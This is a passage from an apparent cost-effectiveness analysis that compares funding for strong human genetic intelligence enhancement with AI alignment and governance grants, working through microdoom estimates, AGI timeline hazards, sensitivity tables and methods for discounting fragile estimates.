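| Share entering capabilities | 3% | 10% |
| Risk added by each, in microdooms | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Break-even ratio (a/h) | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Actual ratio (c/s) | 3 | 10 |
| Net effect of 1,000 enhanced people | 45 microdooms averted | 217 microdooms added |

In the negative case, companies recruit more of the enhanced people, and insight limits 90% of progress in exploratory research instead of the 50% assumed for alignment. This makes each enhanced capabilities researcher worth 3.1 typical ones.

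If greater ability multiplies output equally in both fields, the multiplier cancels out of the break-even ratio. A higher estimate of what enhanced people can do then increases the estimated size of the effect, but not the probability that the effect is good.

The net sign N in the general equation is the net effect divided by the benefit alone:

N = 1 − (c × h) / (s × a)

It is about 0.5 in the positive case and −2.3 in the negative case. The lower limit of −1 given earlier applies only when the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit.

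Neither case describes how able people choose careers today. With 3,000 people in safety and 100,000 in capabilities, c/s is 33, far above both break-even ratios. The result hardly depends on the 100,000 figure. If the real number were 50,000, each capabilities worker would add twice as much risk, but enhanced people choosing in today's proportions would go into capabilities about half as often.

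The value of delay matters much more. Suppose an extra year helps only by giving the same safety researchers another year of work. In the logarithmic model, 5% more research averts about 850 microdooms, so a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points instead of one. The break-even ratio then rises to 68, and enhancement lowers the risk overall even with today's career choices. With those choices, it raises the risk once a year's delay is worth more than about 0.17 percentage points.

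A year is probably worth more than that, because it also gives governments and the public time to respond, which extra researchers don't. Greenblatt's estimates fall by 26 points under a strong agreement with a slowdown, though part of that drop comes from enforcement and extra effort. So if enhanced people were just faster versions of today's able people and chose the same careers, they would probably raise the risk.

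Strong enhancement looks better than this for two reasons. First, most of its value comes from worlds where AGI arrives late, often because governments have restricted it. Fewer people in those worlds could build careers at companies that scale up AI, so the danger would come mainly from exploratory research, which a ban might not stop. Second, extraordinary people might solve alignment problems that no number of today's researchers could, or find a way to make the world safe without solving them. This would raise a without raising h as much, provided they didn't also find an easier route to AGI.

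A net sign of 0.2 is a reasonable working value for strong enhancement. It corresponds to a 60% chance that enhancement helps and a 40% chance that it does equally large harm. This value is a judgement, and anything from −0.5 to 0.6 seems defensible. Zero is more reasonable for gains of a few IQ points across a population, such as those from removing lead, though removing lead is still worth doing for children's health.

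### Why funders can't choose the shares

A funder could improve the odds that enhancement reduces the risk by offering it only to people who will work on safety. TsviBT assumes that this won't be possible, and that anyone who wants a strong method will eventually be able to get it. Choosing who deserves to be more intelligent would be hard to defend morally, and the people left out would resist. Parents also use reprogenetics already, screening embryos to reduce disease risks, and society has a strong interest in giving them equal access to later versions of the technology.

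Funders also can't decide how others will use the research. One critic told TsviBT that such decisions would fall to the public in democracies and to a few rulers elsewhere. With reprogenetics, the child would choose a career about twenty years after the parents chose the genome.

Another commenter proposed offering parents free cognitive enhancement if they also accepted changes meant to increase empathy and compassion. Even if geneticists could do this, somebody would have to define good character, and the most ambitious parents could pay for the cognitive part alone. Personality is also harder to predict from genes than intelligence is. TsviBT would leave such choices to parents and opposes developing a polygenic score for obedience.

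TsviBT argues that open access has a safety advantage. A technology available to everyone would strengthen the majority that wants dangerous research stopped, whereas a small group with exclusive access might escape society's control. But this advantage depends on widespread use, and a programme producing a thousand enhanced children a year would create only a small minority in its first decades, however open the rules were.

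Funders can still influence the environment these people grow up in. Good schools, able friends and well-paid safety jobs might increase s or reduce c. TsviBT suspects that mistreatment at school drives some gifted children towards AI capabilities research, but has no idea whether the share is 4% or 40%. A funder could study this among today's gifted children.

### Ordinary grants can backfire too

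A fair comparison applies the same test to alignment grants, because alignment research can also speed up AI. For example, training models on human feedback grew partly out of alignment research and later helped make chatbots useful products.

On the assumptions above, a typical safety researcher averts 5.8 microdooms. If the same work also advances AI as much as a typical capabilities researcher's would, it adds 1 microdoom, for a net benefit of 4.8 and a net sign of 0.83 (4.8 / 5.8). The work does net harm only if it advances AI as much as about six capabilities researchers would. A few influential methods may have done that, but most grants probably don't. Rethink Priorities' default settings imply a more pessimistic net sign of 0.4, which raised the alignment benchmark from $1.5 million to $3.75 million per microdoom.

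Alignment funders have more control than enhancement funders over whether their grants raise or lower the risk. They can avoid projects with obvious commercial uses, ask researchers to keep some results private and stop paying if the work goes wrong.

Policy grants can backfire by moving AI development to places where developers are less careful. The hypothetical national testing law cuts risk by 1,000 microdooms, or 0.1 percentage points. If moving all of the country's advanced AI development abroad would add two percentage points of risk, the law raises risk overall once it drives more than 5% of that development abroad. An international agreement avoids much of this problem but is harder to get.

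A campaign can also fail and leave the other side stronger. If it raises the chance of one bill by a percentage point but provokes lobbying that lowers the chance of an equally valuable bill by half a point, the net sign is 0.5. That is a reasonable working value for governance grants in general. Weak laws have led to stronger ones more often than not, but industry now spends heavily in response. This value raises the working price from $1 million to $2 million per microdoom. As with alignment grants, a funder can see much of the harm within a few years and change course.

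### When help and harm nearly cancel

The programme in the earlier invented example has a 3% chance of changing the risk by 20,000 microdooms, or two percentage points. If such a change has a 51% chance of being a reduction, the net sign is 0.02 and the expected benefit is only 12 microdooms. That average combines a 1.53% chance of removing two percentage points of risk with a 1.47% chance of adding them. An alignment grant that reliably averts 12 microdooms has the same expected value with almost none of the danger.

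A funder who cares only about expected microdooms should be indifferent between the two grants, but one who gives extra weight to causing harm should prefer the alignment grant. This extra weight can change decisions even about ordinary safety work. One user of a cost-effectiveness tool from Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that a small alignment project had negative value under nearly all of the tool's risk-averse settings. Enhancement would probably do worse under those settings, since it is less clear whether enhancement helps or harms.

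An expected net effect near zero also makes it valuable to learn whether the programme would help or harm. If a study could predict this correctly 60% of the time, a funder who went ahead only after a favourable result would expect to avert 66 microdooms, compared with 12 without the study. Besides finding out whether able people can do alignment research, the study would need to compare how many of them go into safety with how many go into capabilities, and test whether teaching, money or friends can change that ratio.

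## A full comparison worked through, with sensitivity tests

Suppose a programme brings strong reprogenetics forward from year 15 to year 10. The general equation gives the programme's benefit in microdooms, and the benchmark price for alignment grants converts that benefit into a break-even cost.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the five years gained, at a 5% yearly hazard | 18,000 microdooms | Sourced: TsviBT's timing model |
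| Chance that the method works and parents use it | 0.3 | Illustrative |
| Chance that the enhanced people then solve the problem | 0.2 | Illustrative |
| Chance that AGI ends in catastrophe without them | 0.3 | Illustrative, but between Greenblatt's 19% and 45% |
| Net sign | 0.5 | Illustrative: 75% chance of help, 25% of equal harm |
| Benchmark price per microdoom | $690,000 | Derived: logarithmic model, 3,000 people, $4 million a career |

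Multiplying the first five rows, with the timing model's output left unrounded, gives about 165 microdooms. At $690,000 per microdoom, the break-even cost for the whole five years is about $114 million.

The "sourced" label on the first row overstates the evidence for the 5% hazard, which TsviBT chose to illustrate the model and did not estimate from data. In the same post, TsviBT asks readers to scale the results down for the chance that the enhanced group fails and the chance that AGI turns out well anyway. The 0.2 and 0.3 make those two corrections, so they don't double-count any doubt.

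### What five years would cost

A break-even cost is useful only when compared with the actual cost, and nobody has published an actual cost. The earlier formula for months gained assumed that 1% more spending on the bottleneck speeds it up by 0.5%. Finishing fifteen years of work in ten means going 1.5 times as fast, which would then take 2.25 times the annual spending (1.5 squared). If the bottleneck already receives $3 million a year, the programme has to add $3.75 million a year for ten years, or $37.5 million in total. If it already receives $30 million a year, the programme has to add $375 million over the ten years.

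On these inputs, enhancement is more cost-effective than alignment research only if current spending on the bottleneck is below about $9 million a year.

Advocates' documents don't make clear which side of that line the field is on. *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* concedes that outsiders will generally find the field hard to speed up, because it consists mostly of sciences that already have significant resources. The Berkeley Genomics Project, a two-person group that promotes reprogenetics, replies that the steps between today's methods and strong ones are neglected, but it calls tractability "hard to say" and gives no figure for years gained. It would spend extra money on running conferences, paying academic consultants and editing a podcast, among other things, and their effect on a laboratory bottleneck is harder to estimate than that of a laboratory grant.

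At $3 million, the middle of TsviBT's quoted range, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 enhancement round would match the benchmark if it brought strong enhancement forward by about seven weeks.

### Other hazards, and other forecasts

The table repeats the calculation with every other input unchanged. The last column assumes that five years cost $37.5 million, the case most favourable to enhancement.

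| Forecast for AGI | Microdooms averted | Break-even cost | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 282 | $195 million | $130,000 |
| 5% a year | 165 | $114 million | $230,000 |
| 10% a year | 23 | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| 20% a year | 0.19 | $130,000 | $200 million |
| 80% within ten years, then 3% a year | 77 | $53 million | $490,000 |

At 20% a year, enhancement fails even the most lenient test in the literature. NunoSempere would reject any project that costs more than around $30 million per microdoom, which is the estimated cost of the largest effort humanity could plausibly mount, with 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to remove all existential risk.

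A constant hazard makes these results far too sensitive to a forecaster's median. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Automated coding here means AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using it. Someone who turned each median into a constant hazard for AGI would conclude that enhancement had lost more than 99% of its value. But news about 2028 is weak evidence about the 2070s, when enhanced people would finish their work if the technology arrived in 2036.

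Whole forecasts differ much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and its quartile dates for arrival within that period imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the remaining 20 percentage points are spread evenly from 2065 to 2100, five years of acceleration are worth about 29,000 microdooms before the other factors are applied, close to the figure in the 3% row.

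*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts much faster AI progress. One of its authors gives automated coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if nobody slows development. Those numbers imply a hazard of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year from then until 2035. If AGI followed the same timeline and the hazard then fell to 3%, the acceleration would be worth about 8,500 microdooms, less than a third of the panel's figure. If the hazard stayed at 13%, the acceleration would be worth 540 microdooms.

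So two people can disagree completely about this decade and still roughly agree about the value of enhancement, if they agree about the decades after 2035. The group's model gave nearly 90% by 2035, but the same author cut this to 80% to allow for unknowns. This caution roughly doubles the probability left for later years, and therefore the value of enhancement.

### One enhanced researcher against one hired today

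The 0.2 chance of solving the problem treats the enhanced people as a group. A calculation for one person tests whether it is reasonable.

Assume strong reprogenetics already exists at the $100,000 per child guessed in the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. On the earlier working values, one child in a hundred enters alignment and then does as much as 1.6 typical researchers. At a 5% hazard, there is a 36% chance that AGI hasn't settled the outcome by the child's twentieth birthday. A typical career averts 5.8 microdooms, so the child averts

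0.01 × 1.6 × 0.36 × 5.8 ≈ 0.033 microdooms

Paying the salaries of those who join adds about $14,000 per child on average, bringing the total to $114,000. That is $3.4 million per microdoom averted, five times the cost per microdoom of hiring a researcher now. The same $114,000 spent on hiring averts 0.17 microdooms.

| | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|
| Hiring an existing researcher | $690,000 |
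| Enhanced child, 5% hazard | $3.4 million |
| The same, if AI halves the value of human researchers by then | $6.9 million |
| Enhanced child, 10% hazard | $9.3 million |
| Enhanced child, 20% hazard | $94 million |

About 12% of enhanced children would have to choose alignment work for the enhanced child to match the hired researcher at a 5% hazard. 1% could be enough if each did the work of nine typical researchers, the optimistic case for output. Neither is impossible, but the evidence on today's most able people doesn't support either.

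This result is hard to reconcile with the first calculation. A 0.2 chance of preventing a catastrophe that is otherwise 30% likely averts 60,000 microdooms. In the logarithmic model, each doubling of the field averts about 12,000, so ordinary research would need five doublings to match that, or about 90,000 more typical researchers or 57,000 enhanced ones. If 1% of enhanced children join the field, nearly six million children would have to be enhanced, more than are born in the United States in a year.

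A programme producing a thousand children a year for twenty years would add about 200 enhanced researchers. The same model implies they would avert about 1,800 microdooms, which is equivalent to a 0.006 chance of solving the problem instead of 0.2. The break-even cost for the five years would then fall from $114 million to $3.4 million.

The 0.2 therefore reflects a belief, which TsviBT openly holds, that people of extraordinary ability could do what no realistic number of today's researchers can. In an *FAQ* on timelines, TsviBT adds that the progress humanity most needs may also depend on qualities such as wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight, which are probably even harder to increase than intelligence. If so, the hope is that enough parents will use the technology for some children to have the whole combination by chance. That is a coherent reason to expect a breakthrough from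 a large cohort, but the chance of success then depends on uptake, so a funder who has a small programme in mind should use a number much lower than 0.2.

### Varying one input at a time

The next table varies each input across a plausible range while holding the others at their starting values. The last column gives the point at which alignment grants become the better buy, assuming that five years cost $37.5 million.

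| Input (starting value) | Range | Break-even cost | Alignment wins if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sign (0.5) | −0.5 to 0.6 | none, up to $136 million | below 0.17 |
| Yearly hazard (5%) | 20% to 3% | $130,000 to $195 million | above 8% |
| Chance that enhanced people solve the problem (0.2) | 0.006 to 0.6 | $3.4 million to $341 million | below 0.07 |
| Benchmark price ($690,000) | $300,000 to $10 million | $49 million to $1.6 billion | below $230,000 |
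| Chance that the method works and parents use it (0.3) | 0.05 to 0.6 | $19 million to $227 million | below 0.10 |
| Chance of catastrophe otherwise (0.3) | 0.1 to 0.9 | $38 million to $341 million | below 0.10 |
| Average length of the research (20 years) | 40 to 10 | $47 million to $183 million | above 45 years |
| Childhood before useful work (20 years) | 25 to 15 | $88 million to $147 million | above 41 years |

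The net sign comes first because only it can make the programme worse than nothing. Varying the hazard changes the answer by a factor of about 1,500, the chance of solving the problem by a factor of 100, and the benchmark price by a factor of 33. Current spending on the bottleneck also belongs near the top. It doesn't affect the break-even cost, but assuming $300 million a year instead of $3 million raises the programme's cost from $37.5 million to $3.75 billion.

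Five inputs can each reverse the ranking: the net sign, the hazard, the chance of solving the problem, the chance that the method works, and the spending on the bottleneck. The other four change only the margin. One of these is the age at which an enhanced child starts useful work. Critics and advocates argue about whether that is 15 or 25, and TsviBT points to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was making significant contributions by about 20. At a 5% hazard, changing the starting age from 15 to 25 changes the break-even cost by less than a factor of two.

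The chance of catastrophe affects the ranking even less than it appears to in the table. If alignment research removes a fixed share of the risk, a funder who triples their estimate of the risk should also triple their estimate of the benefit of alignment grants, and the ranking stays the same.

Testing inputs one at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. Enhancement stays ahead if the hazard is raised to 7%, which gives a break-even cost of $55 million, or if the net sign is lowered to 0.3, which gives $68 million. With both changes, the break-even cost falls to $33 million and alignment comes out ahead.

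It therefore helps to change several inputs at once, using the working values from earlier sections, which are 80% within ten years and 3% a year afterwards for the forecast, and 0.2 for the net sign. The programme then averts 31 microdooms instead of 165. The benchmark has to change too, since alignment grants can also do harm. Dividing $1.5 million per microdoom by a net sign between 0.4 and 0.83 gives a price of $1.8 million to $3.75 million. The break-even cost is then $55 million to $115 million. This range includes the original answer almost by coincidence, because the benefit fell fivefold while the price rose by up to the same factor. On these values, enhancement is more cost-effective if less than about $4 million to $9 million a year is spent on the bottleneck. However, this still assumes a 0.2 chance of solving the problem. If the chance is 0.006, the break-even cost is at most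 $3.5 million.

### Adding governance

The next table applies all three chains to $37.5 million. The governance column uses the invented campaign for a national testing law, in which $5 million adds one percentage point to the chance of passage. The calculation assumes that each further $5 million adds another point.

| | Enhancement | Alignment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | The technology five years sooner | 9.4 research careers | 7.5 points on the chance of passage |
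| Risk at stake, in microdooms | 18,000 | 5.8 per career | 1,000 |
| Further chances | 0.3 works, 0.2 solves, 0.3 catastrophe otherwise | already included | 0.4 enforced, 0.5 would not have happened anyway |
| Microdooms averted, before harm | 329 | 54 | 15 |
| Net sign | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Microdooms averted | 165 | 45 | 7.5 |

Enhancement's lead depends on the assumption that only $3 million a year is spent on the bottleneck. If the figure is $30 million a year, the same grant gains about seven months and averts roughly 20 microdooms, so alignment is more cost-effective by a wide margin.

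Governance comes last because a testing law doesn't remove much risk. At the general working price of $1 million per microdoom, governance grants would avert about 38 microdooms before accounting for harm and 19 after. Greenblatt's estimates imply that a strong international agreement would avert 260,000 microdooms. With the other governance inputs unchanged, the money would need to raise the chance of such an agreement by only about 0.6 percentage points to match enhancement's 165. One commenter on *Thresholds 1*, a post about benchmarks for this kind of giving, thinks work to slow AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point, or $10,000 per microdoom, but gives no calculation. At that price, the enhancement programme's break-even cost would be $1.6 million, and governance would be far more cost-effective.

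A pause in AI development also makes the enhancement programme more valuable. At a 10% hazard, the programme averts 23 microdooms with no pause and about 540 with a 30-year pause, so a campaign that adds one percentage point to the chance of such a pause adds about 5 microdooms to the programme's value, on top of the campaign's direct effect. A funder who supports both should count those 5 microdooms only once.

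### Why best guesses mislead

All the calculations so far use a single number for each input, which doesn't distort the result for some inputs. For example, a funder who thinks the method is equally likely to have a 5% or a 55% chance of working can use the average, 30%, because the expected benefit rises in proportion to that chance.

The hazard is different because the benefit falls sharply as the hazard rises. In the invented forecast below, the most likely hazard is 30% a year, and AGI has a 78% chance of arriving within ten years.

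| Yearly hazard | Probability that this is the right one | Gain from five years' acceleration, in microdooms | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.09 | almost none |
| 10% | 20% | 2,600 | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 18,000 | 33% |
| 3% | 10% | 31,000 | 57% |

With the other inputs at their starting values, the most likely hazard gives a break-even cost of about $500, while the average over all four rows gives $34 million. A fifth of the probability accounts for nine-tenths of the value, so an estimate that uses only the most likely hazard leaves out nearly all of the value.

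TsviBT's *FAQ* uses this to argue that people should concentrate on long timelines, where they can still win, because very few plans would work if AGI is five years away. That is sound advice for choosing among plans that all fail on short timelines, but it is not a reason to prefer enhancement to alignment or governance grants, which may do some good on both short and long timelines.

Skewed inputs cause a related error. In NunoSempere's simulation of safety research, averting 165 microdooms would cost $44 million at the median rate but $12 million at the mean rate. Averaging over long timelines for enhancement but using the median for alignment therefore biases the comparison towards enhancement by a factor of nearly four.

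A short simulation handles both problems:

1. Choose a distribution for each input. NunoSempere suggests a rough lower and upper bound, with a lognormal curve for quantities that have no upper limit and a beta curve for probabilities. The net sign needs a curve that includes negative values.
2. Draw one value of each input at random, and calculate the microdooms averted by the enhancement programme and by the same money spent on alignment and governance.
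3. Repeat at least 10,000 times. With a spread as wide as in NunoSempere's results, that leaves a standard error of about 3% in the average.
4. Average the microdooms for each option, not the cost per microdoom, and compare the averages.
5. Fix one input at a time and run it again. The inputs that shrink the spread most are the ones driving the uncertainty.

If three independent lognormal inputs each have a tenfold range, their product has a range of about 54-fold. That is wider than any of the three inputs, but much narrower than the thousandfold range from multiplying all the extremes together. NunoSempere's remark that multiplying many wide distributions often gives a narrower one is true only in comparison with multiplying the extremes.

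The simulation also has to account for correlations between inputs, which independent draws would miss. For example, late AGI is less likely to end in catastrophe, so the chance might be 19% instead of 30% in those cases. Applying the lower figure to the 3% and 5% rows of the table cuts the expected gain by a third, because those rows contain most of the gain. Estimates for alignment grants also need to account for timing. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated only by 2045, the safety community will have had twenty more years to build up resources but may lack great opportunities to spend them. That would lower the value of an extra safety researcher in the late-AGI scenarios where enhancement matters most.

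### What to find out next

How much time a dollar buys is a better candidate for study than the hazard in the 2070s or the achievements of people seven standard deviations above the mean, even if those inputs influence the result more. More forecasting research may not settle the hazard, and nobody can test what such people would achieve until some exist.

Suppose a funder has $10 million, accepts the starting inputs, and thinks current spending on the bottleneck is equally likely to be $3 million, $30 million or $300 million a year. Alignment grants would avert 14.5 microdooms. Enhancement would avert about 55, 5.5 or 0.5, depending on current spending, for an average of 20. The funder would therefore choose enhancement, although alignment grants would avert more in two of the three cases. Knowing the true spending figure in advance would raise the expected number averted from 20 to 28.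 Even an audit that could tell the $3 million case from the others only 80% of the time would raise it by about 3.4, as much as $2.4 million in alignment grants would avert.

Knowing for certain whether enhancement helps or harms would be worth more, about 14 microdooms. But a study that was right 60% of the time would add less than half a microdoom in this case, because an unfavourable result would leave the two options almost equal in value.

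An audit would have to list the laboratories and companies working on the epigenetics of eggs and sperm, add up their budgets, and ask biologists outside the field what more money would change. TsviBT has offered to pay a geneticist or stem cell biologist, nominated by a sceptic, to criticise the claim that philanthropists can speed up this research, and admits to not being fully satisfied with the checks so far. A funder considering even one grant from the enhancement round could afford to pay for several such reviews.

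## How to check someone else's estimate

A reviewer can find most of the serious errors in a cost-effectiveness estimate without rebuilding it. Five questions cover the arguments people have made about enhancement.

### Does it compare the next dollar with the next dollar?

TsviBT's choice between being the 3,000th person in AI safety and the third in enhancement passes this test, because it compares adding one person to each field. Comparing TsviBT's one percentage point for ten years of acceleration with the logarithmic model's 5.8 microdooms fails it, because the first is the benefit of a whole programme and the second is the benefit of one safety career. The programme looks about 1,700 times as good, but that ratio isn't meaningful without an estimate of how many careers the ten years of acceleration would take.

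Low crowding does make an additional person more valuable. If returns diminish logarithmically in both fields and doubling either one is worth the same, the third person in one field achieves about 1,200 times as much as the 3,000th in the other. Doubling AI safety averts about 12,000 microdooms in that model. If doubling a two-person field averted only about 10 microdooms, its third member would match a new safety researcher.

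You can't tell from a headcount whether the doubling averts even 10. A field may be empty because nobody has noticed it, or because the people who looked found nothing they could do. TsviBT concedes that neglected work on strong enhancement may be unpromising because it is difficult.

The count of three also leaves out biologists who are removing the same obstacles for other reasons. If there are 1,000 of them, the newcomer's advantage falls from 1,200-fold to threefold, and even that figure holds only if the two doublings are equally valuable.

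### Does it multiply in every necessary condition?

One supporter of enhancement described it in a forum reply as a life plan for solving alignment and gave it a 20–30% chance of a major impact. The reply lists four conditions that must all hold. The table shows how likely each condition would have to be, given that the ones above it hold, for the combined probability to reach 25%.

| Condition | If all four are equally likely | On the expert panel's AGI dates | On the earlier working values |
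|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists develop the technology | 71% | 83% | 30%, together with adoption |
| Enough parents adopt it | 71% | 83% | included above |
| The effect favours safety over danger | 71% | 83% | 60% |
| The children grow up before AGI | 71% | 44% | 9% |
| All four | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |

The supporter calls time the biggest problem. Developing the methods would take ten years, and the children would need another thirty to grow up and have an effect, so AGI would have to arrive in 2062 or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives about a 44% chance of that, so the other three conditions would have to average 83%. Under the working forecast, which puts the chance of AGI at 80% within ten years and 3% a year afterwards, the chance is only 9%, so the total can't reach 20% even if everything else is certain.

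An 83% chance that the effect favours safety is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the reply. According to the reply, a huge number of very smart people are already working to build unaligned AGI, and nobody has studied whether genes influence the inclination to work on reducing existential risk. Parents would select for that inclination only if they already took the risk seriously.

The product is an upper limit, since all four conditions could hold and enhanced people could still solve nothing. But a reviewer can also make the estimate too low by dividing the plan into too many steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each, for example, give only a 35% chance overall. Each condition has to be necessary, and its probability should assume that the others hold. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2062, biologists will have had much longer to make the technology work. Raising that probability from 30%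 to 50% lifts the total from 1.6% to 2.7%, which is still a tenth of the supporter's figure.

### Does the base rate measure the same benefit?

In the comments on *How to Make Superbabies*, Vasco Grilo judged genetic enhancement by a base rate, the typical return on similar spending. Grilo started from an estimate by Davidson (2022), in *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, that average research and development (R&D) does 45 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to someone on $50,000 a year. The calculation then runs:

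1. Cash does about 100 times as much good for someone on $500 a year, so R&D is 45% as cost-effective as giving to the very poor.
2. Giving to the very poor is about a third as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so R&D is at 15% of a top charity.
3. Grilo rates a charity for farmed shrimp 64,300 times as cost-effective as a top charity, which makes it about 429,000 times as good as average R&D.

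Grilo could imagine enhancement being ten times as good as typical R&D, which is nowhere near enough to compete with the shrimp.

Another commenter, Kave, argued that making research more productive could do far better than simply funding more of it, and that extraordinary researchers would make it more productive. Kave also cares about enhancement because it might cut existential risk, a different kind of benefit from economic growth. Grilo thought these points were fair but too weak to close the gap, and doubted that reducing near-term extinction risk is astronomically cost-effective.

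Grilo's base rate is a good answer to the claim that enhancement is an outstanding way to make the world richer. Davidson thinks the figure of 45 could easily be off by a factor of two or three, and that the best projects might do much better. Even so, anyone who claims a multiple in the thousands has a lot to explain.

The base rate is much less informative for AI risk. Davidson's figure leaves out the possibility that R&D raises catastrophic risks, so it doesn't measure what Kave cares about. Davidson does give some support to Kave's point about productivity, citing better science policy as an example of a project with potentially higher returns. But the possibility of a high return isn't evidence of one, and even if Grilo chose the wrong comparison class, the right one may not give a large number.

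The hurdle of 429,000 is also irrelevant to a choice between enhancement and alignment, because most of it comes from the shrimp. At $1.5 million per microdoom, and counting only people alive now, alignment grants save a life for about $190. Top charities save one for about $5,000, and average R&D, which is 15% as cost-effective as those charities, does so for the equivalent of $33,000. Enhancement therefore has to be about 180 times as cost-effective as average R&D to match alignment.

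If the value of projects follows a lognormal distribution whose 97.5th percentile is 100 times the median, a spread Kave mentions, about one project in 3,000 would be at least 180 times as good as the average. A multiple of 180 is therefore demanding but not absurd. Fewer than one project in ten billion would be at least 429,000 times as good as the average.

### How far should a fragile estimate shrink?

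A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Few restaurants deserve 5 stars, and three reviews are weak evidence. Holden Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A donor should start with a prior, which is what they would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

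If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the right answer is an average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances. When the prior is centred on zero, because the typical project does nothing for AI risk, this becomes

adjusted value = estimate × S² / (S² + E²)

where S is the SD of the true values across projects and E is the SD of the error in this estimate.

The table applies the formula to microdooms averted per $1 million. The alignment figure comes from the working price of $1.5 million, and the enhancement figure from the worked comparison (165 microdooms for $37.5 million). The values of S and E are invented.

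| | Estimate | E | Adjusted, if S is 0.5 | Adjusted, if S is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment grants | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Enhancement | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

If E is as large as the estimate, the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. Assuming an E this small favors enhancement, because the choice of hazard rate alone can change enhancement's estimate 1,500-fold.

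If S is 0.5, enhancement goes from more than six times as good as alignment to about a sixth as good. If S is 5, it stays well ahead. The ranking flips when S is about 1.8, which would mean that roughly one project in six averts microdooms for less than $560,000 each. So two reviewers who accept the same estimate can still disagree about what to fund if they disagree about how common excellent projects are. Rethink Priorities called scenarios with costs of about $180,000 or less per microdoom implausible, which favours the smaller values of S.

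Karnofsky objects to the common practice of multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10% or 20% and calling the result conservative. With S at 0.5, the formula gives a discount of nearly eightyfold for enhancement, while a tenfold discount leaves it at 0.44, still ahead of alignment's 0.33. A higher estimate can even have a lower adjusted value. If an advocate doubles the estimate by assuming that enhanced people are twice as productive, and the error also doubles, the adjusted value roughly halves.

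Alignment estimates need the same treatment. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates comparing safety charities. Michael Dickens replied that anyone making them would have to invent highly uncertain inputs, and that changing those inputs would radically change the results, though he still thinks people should make more of them. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years, while a line of safety research can go in and out of fashion in a few. An E of 0.5 may therefore be too low for alignment. If E is 2 and S is 0.5, alignment's adjusted value drops to 0.04, slightly below enhancement's, and neither estimate is very informative.

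In a reply under Karnofsky's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the principle but argued that the formula's bell curve is the wrong shape for some questions. If a few projects really are thousands of times better than the rest, the formula shrinks extreme estimates too much.

Reviewers can also count a doubt twice. GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one experiment. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction on top of that. The enhancement estimate also includes a 0.3 chance that the method works and parents use it. E should cover only the doubts the model leaves out.

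### The highest of several noisy numbers

Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a further bias, even when each estimate is right on average, because that option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (SDs) of the error. With thirty options, the excess is about 2 SDs, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

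Real differences between the options reduce the bias, though less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised their figure for the bias from 0.22 to 0.54 SDs for true values one SD apart. The bias almost disappears when the true values are three SDs apart.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the bias inflates the highest one without changing the ranking. Unequal noise is worse because it can also change the ranking. titotal simulated 30 charities whose true values came from the same distribution, but gave half of the estimates errors four times as large as the rest. The highest estimate belonged to one of the noisier charities 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually wrong. A donor who ignored the noisier half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate. The best results came from shrinking every estimate with Smith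 and Winkler's version of the formula above, which multiplied the noisier estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8.

The simulation assumes that the true value of speculative projects varies no more than that of well-tested ones. Advocates of enhancement would dispute that, and if they are right, their estimates need a smaller discount.

This comparison involves more than one round of selection. Advocates pick strong reprogenetics from half a dozen routes to higher intelligence, and a funder then compares it with the alignment and governance grants that look most cost-effective. The estimate for the superintelligence ban campaign, $5,800 per microdoom, is the lowest of the governance estimates, so its rank is the most likely to result from a mistake.

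Errors that affect every option equally, such as an overestimate of the danger from AI, do less damage because they cancel when the options are compared. An error about timelines doesn't cancel, because putting AGI too far in the future greatly inflates the estimated value of enhancement but raises that of alignment work only slightly.

### Does it value one choice or a portfolio?

TsviBT's *FAQ* argues that enhancement belongs in a balanced portfolio because donors who believe that AGI is near will each give to something else without checking what the others fund. Enhancement will then get too little money, even if those donors are right about AGI. One critic who considers enhancement a secondary strategy would also give it some money as a hedge.

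The argument works when returns diminish quickly. Suppose the first million dollars for enhancement averts 2 microdooms, the second averts 1, the third 0.5, and so on, while alignment grants avert 0.67 per million however much the funder gives. The results for a $10 million budget are:

| Allocation | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| All to alignment | 6.7 |
| All to enhancement | 4.0 |
| $2 million to enhancement, $8 million to alignment | 8.3 |

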